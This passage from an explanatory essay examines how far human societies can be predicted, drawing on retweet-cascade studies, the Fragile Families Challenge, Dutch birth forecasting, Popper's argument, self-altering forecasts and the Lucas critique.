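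Companies that sell simulations could enter tournaments that already work this way. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran one in the second quarter of 2025 in which 54 bot-makers forecast 348 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 96 of the same questions for comparison. A company could enter its simulation as one bot and a single call to the same language model as another. The difference between their scores would show what the simulated society added.

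The main drawback is the delay. The VIEWS teams had to wait a year for all their outcomes, and a company that updates its language model every few months may have replaced the model it registered by the time the scores arrive. Forecasts over shorter periods can be scored sooner, but accurate forecasts of sales a week ahead wouldn't show that the same simulation can predict a market two years ahead.

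## How far human societies can be predicted at all

A forecast may score badly because the model was poor, or because nobody could have predicted the outcome. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay for more data. Researchers have tried to measure how much forecasts could improve in a few cases with unusually good data, including retweets, school grades and births.

### Predicting retweets

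Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often Twitter users would retweet a link, using only information available before somebody posted it. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language websites. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of data and tested them on the fourth.

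They measured accuracy by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecasts) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose three posts get 1, 2 and 9 retweets, an average of 4. Always guessing 4 gives squared errors of 9, 4 and 25, a total of 38. Forecasts of 2, 2 and 7 give a total of 5, so R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts, is 1 − 5/38, or 0.87.

Information about the link's topic hardly improved the predictions, and R² stayed below 0.05 even when the model also included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised R² to about 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets of the user's last 200 posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset of 183 million posts with complete data. The previous best result of this kind was 0.34. But predictions from a user's past retweets alone were almost as good as those from all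 the information combined, so Martin and colleagues doubted that more information would help much.

### Eight billion simulated cascades

To find out how well a perfect forecaster could do, Martin and colleagues simulated links spreading like an infection through a network of 7 million users, a few of whom had enormous followings. They represented each link's appeal by a reproduction number, R₀, the average number of further people who pass the link on for each person who does. They combined 10,000 starting users with 800 values of R₀ and ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 8 billion runs.

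A forecaster who knows the starting user and R₀ can still be wrong because of luck, so the best possible score is:

R² = 1 − (average variance between runs with the same user and R₀) / (total variance)

This is the law of total variance again, with chance variation as the part that no forecaster can remove. The last column of the table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error as a share of the error from always guessing the average, which is √(1 − R²):

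| What the forecaster knows | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts: basic facts about the user | About 0.2 | 89% |
| Real posts: everything available | 0.48 | 72% |
| Simulation: everything, links vary in appeal by 15% | 0.60 | 63% |
| Simulation: everything, all links identical | 0.93 | 26% |

When all the links are identical, the forecaster benefits from knowing who starts each cascade and how many followers that person has. The R² of 0.93 applies to values of R₀ that produced cascades of about the average size on Twitter. At lower values of R₀, R² reached 0.965.

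Variation in appeal makes cascades harder to predict, even for someone who knows the appeal of every link. Martin and colleagues suggest this is likely because more infectious links produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more by luck. In a simple version where the number of people each person infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R₀, the variance of a cascade's size is R₀/(1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the average size only from 1.25 people to 1.43, but it more than doubles the variance, from 0.39 to 0.87.

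Imperfect knowledge lowers R² further. With identical links and an R₀ of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of R₀ grew from 20% to 30%.

The accuracy of these limits depends on how realistic the simulation's rules are. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that real networks contain close-knit groups, that people have limited attention, and that a few huge cascades can strongly affect R². They also expect the limits to be even lower for other social systems, where data are scarcer. But scarce data alone don't imply lower limits, because they reduce the accuracy forecasters achieve without making the outcome depend more on luck.

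### Early signs and other measures

*Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) reanalysed a set of tweets and showed that researchers could reach very different conclusions from the same data and model. A researcher who measured R² on all the posts would report that 60% of the variance remained unexplained, while one who picked out a subset and measured how well the model ranked successes above failures could call the predictions extremely accurate.

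Given 30 minutes of engagement data, the model in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) ranked a random viral post above a random ordinary one 92% of the time. But only about 5% of posts went viral, so false alarms on even a small share of the rest could outnumber the correct predictions. The model scored 0.43 on a measure that accounts for this, where random guessing scores about 0.05 and a perfect model scores 1. Models given only the content scored about 0.13.

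Many researchers now wait for early data before predicting, partly because forecasts made without it do poorly, according to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020). *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) shows how early data helps with one news story that could reach at most 80 people in the model. After the first share, the distribution of predicted sizes had one peak near zero and another near 65. After dozens of shares, only the upper peak remained.

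Martin and colleagues object that such a forecast amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. It can help a company adjust its advertising but not decide what to make.

### Predicting individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American families. The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 families since the birth of a child around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables about each family, collected by the time the child was nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

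The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse. The task was easier than a true forecast, because the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of half the families.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so averaging them hardly helped. All the teams did badly on the same few families. Salganik and colleagues warn that these results cover only six outcomes in one study, and that predictability probably differs elsewhere.

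For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. Some errors came from events after age nine. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because he had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. In other cases, the survey had missed something or measured it too coarsely. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour and her grandparents looked after her. Another girl had told the survey she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, which didn't convey how violent their relationship was.

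Stories like these are easy to find once the outcome is known. Lundberg and colleagues reduced the risk of hindsight by having someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. They found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Asking more questions can reduce the error from missing information, but it can also increase the error from learning the wrong pattern. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, a model that includes each variable and every pair has 500,500 effects to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. Adding families reduces only the learning error.

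### Births in the Netherlands

In a more recent contest with far more data, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some used a survey of about 1,400 people, and others used government records covering about 6 million.

They scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who did have a child (precision) with the share of actual parents the model found (recall):

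F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model using government records predicted births with a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model also did better when both predicted the same people. Using only people's answers about whether and when they wanted children scored 0.64, higher than the best model using millions of government records, which lacked those answers. A language model trained on written life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the best of the older methods.

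Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on predictive accuracy by simulating the luck in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A couple with a 3% chance of conceiving each month has about 27 months in which to conceive and still give birth within three years, so even without miscarriages they succeed only 56% of the time. For the survey, the ceiling was an F1 of 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%. Biological luck therefore explains some of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score, but much of it has other causes.

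More people would probably not close it. The gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people in the records and about 1,000 in the survey.

### Can anyone know the ceiling?

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know how predictable an outcome is, because any estimate depends on the information available. Something that looks like luck today may become predictable once somebody finds a way to measure it.

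The ceiling that Sivak and colleagues put on predicting births depends on their stated assumptions. They treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, but a medical test might reveal some of these differences, which would raise the ceiling. They also left out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner, and including them would lower it.

If forecasters have tried many methods and types of data and keep getting similar scores, a company shouldn't count on a better model next year, even if one is possible in principle.

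### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Some limits on prediction would remain even if chance played no part in a society. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods, because it depends heavily on what people will learn, and nobody can know that in advance. A forecaster who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it, and a faster computer would face the same problem.

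The content of a discovery seems unpredictable, but a forecaster may need only a date or a rate. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) gives the example of Moore's law, the trend in the performance of computer chips. It held for decades, although nobody knew in advance how engineers would make each new generation.

Trends are less useful for forecasting when the consequences depend on what people invent. Someone modelling shops in 1980 could have extrapolated the price of computers and still left out online shopping. Popper's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of whole societies over decades, and hardly affects a forecast of next month's hospital admissions. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under certain conditions.

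### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can also react to a forecast. Suppose an epidemic would put 9,000 people in hospital if nobody published a forecast, but for every 1,000 admissions in a published forecast, people become cautious enough to prevent 500. If the modellers publish 9,000, only 4,500 people are admitted, and the forecast looks far too high.

The modellers can allow for the reaction to their forecast. If they publish a forecast of f admissions, there will be 9,000 − 0.5f admissions, which equals f when f is 6,000, so a forecast of 6,000 will be correct. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can allow for voters' reactions in this way, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. The forecaster also has to know how people will react, which is hard to measure.

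The method can fail when people react abruptly. If an app tells every driver that one of two roads will be jammed, they may all take the other and jam that instead. Helbing and Balietti describe laboratory experiments in which individual advice led some drivers to stay on their road and others to switch, bringing traffic close to the best possible split. The advice has to be reliable and fair, or drivers stop following it.

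A forecast can also fulfil itself. If customers believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it may fail, but the same bank may survive if they believe a forecast that it is safe. Either forecast can turn out to be correct, so the bank's accounts alone don't determine whether it fails.

These problems affect public forecasts that people can act on in time. The payment-app company can avoid them by keeping its forecast private. If it advertised that 80% of the town would soon use the app, residents who copy their neighbours might join because of the advertisement.

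### When policy changes behaviour

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behaviour can fail when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

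unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, inflation varies randomly around 2% for years, and everybody expects 2%. Unemployment is 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. A modeller fits an equation that matches these data perfectly and concludes that permanent inflation of 6% would reduce unemployment to 3%. But if the government adopts that policy, people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5%.

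Agent-based models have the same weakness if their agents follow fixed rules estimated under the old policy. More data from the same period don't fix this. The modeller can instead include a rule for how agents form expectations, but that rule has to be right too.

The critique doesn't show how much behaviour will change. A small, familiar rise in interest rates may cause little surprise. Helbing and Balietti cite interest rates as a policy with partly foreseeable effects. The risk is greatest for policies that people haven't experienced, which are often the ones governments most want to simulate. Forecasts that assume no change in policy are mostly unaffected.

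### Extremes and events outside the model

For some outcomes, a few extreme cases account for much of the total. If war deaths follow a power law, wars become rarer by the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. If that factor is 32, the deadliest 1% of wars cause about 22% of all war deaths. If it is 13, they cause about 66%. These two cases are hard to tell apart from data because there are so few very large wars.

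Averages also become much harder to estimate. In the first case the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error formula fails, and halving the error takes about eight times as many runs instead of four. This mainly affects forecasts of totals and averages. Modellers can still use the usual methods to estimate the median or the chance that a war exceeds a given size.

Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, argues that some extreme events are preceded by warning signs. He thinks financial crashes come from traders reinforcing one another's behaviour, which may leave signs beforehand, and so are not just larger versions of ordinary losses. He reports that he and others have published successful predictions of crashes before they happened. As with Aaru's election forecasts, a reader would need the complete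 list of predictions, including the false alarms, to judge that record.

Other events lie outside the model. If the payment-app model contains no rival company, no run will end with a rival taking over the town. Helbing and Balietti point out that the rules of a society can themselves change, unlike the laws of physics as we understand them. Events outside the model matter most over long periods. If something outside the model has a 2% chance of upsetting the forecast each year, the chance that this has happened at least once rises from 2% after one year to 45% after thirty.

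### The case for partial prediction

Helbing and Balietti accept many of these difficulties but conclude that prediction in social systems is "more powerful than is usually believed". Some behaviour is certainly regular. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time.

Totals can be predictable even when individual outcomes aren't. If a million people each have an independent 15% chance of having a child, the number who do will almost always be within about 1,000 of 150,000, but nobody can tell who they will be. Sornette makes a similar argument using cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, nobody can find out exactly what each cell will do without running the program. Researchers found that simpler rules could still predict the broad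 pattern of some of them.

The total of many individual choices can be predicted well only if individual accidents cancel out. They don't in a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, so early draws change the odds of later ones. Births also vary more than a calculation that treats couples as independent suggests, because a recession can change many couples' plans at once.

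Short-term forecasts avoid much of this difficulty because there is less time for discoveries, new policies or accidents to occur. Helbing and Balietti describe traffic lights that measure approaching groups of cars and turn green as the cars arrive. The forecast covers only a short time, but using it to control the lights reduces travel times and fuel use.

It may also be easier to predict what will happen under certain conditions than when those conditions will arise. *FuturICT* (Helbing, 2011) uses this distinction to separate predictive models from forecasts. An engineer can find out which load would break a bridge without knowing when such a load will arrive. Similarly, a modeller might find that one bank's failure would bring down five others, without predicting when it will fail. Such a prediction doesn't need a date, but the Lucas critique still applies if the condition is a new policy.

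Helbing and Balietti also argue that the 2008 financial crisis spread in a "quite logical" way, from American housing to banks and then to the world economy, even though nobody could have given exact dates. But they wrote this in 2010, when the order was already known. Xu and colleagues repeat a saying that no theory can predict an economic crisis, but theories to explain one are everywhere. A list of likely next steps published before a crisis would be much better evidence that the order of events can be predicted.

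Prediction isn't always necessary. Helbing and Balietti suggest that regulators could stop financial bubbles from growing by adding some randomness to the market, without knowing when a bubble would burst or even whether one existed. A simulation could help test such a rule, although traders might learn to evade it.

Helbing hoped to develop these ideas in FuturICT, a proposed European project that would have combined live data with simulations of society. It was competing for up to €1 billion in funding over ten years. He said the project did not aim to make long-term forecasts, and compared the predictions he wanted to weather forecasts, which are useful even though they cover only a short period. The European Commission chose two other projects in 2013, so the plan was never tested on that scale.
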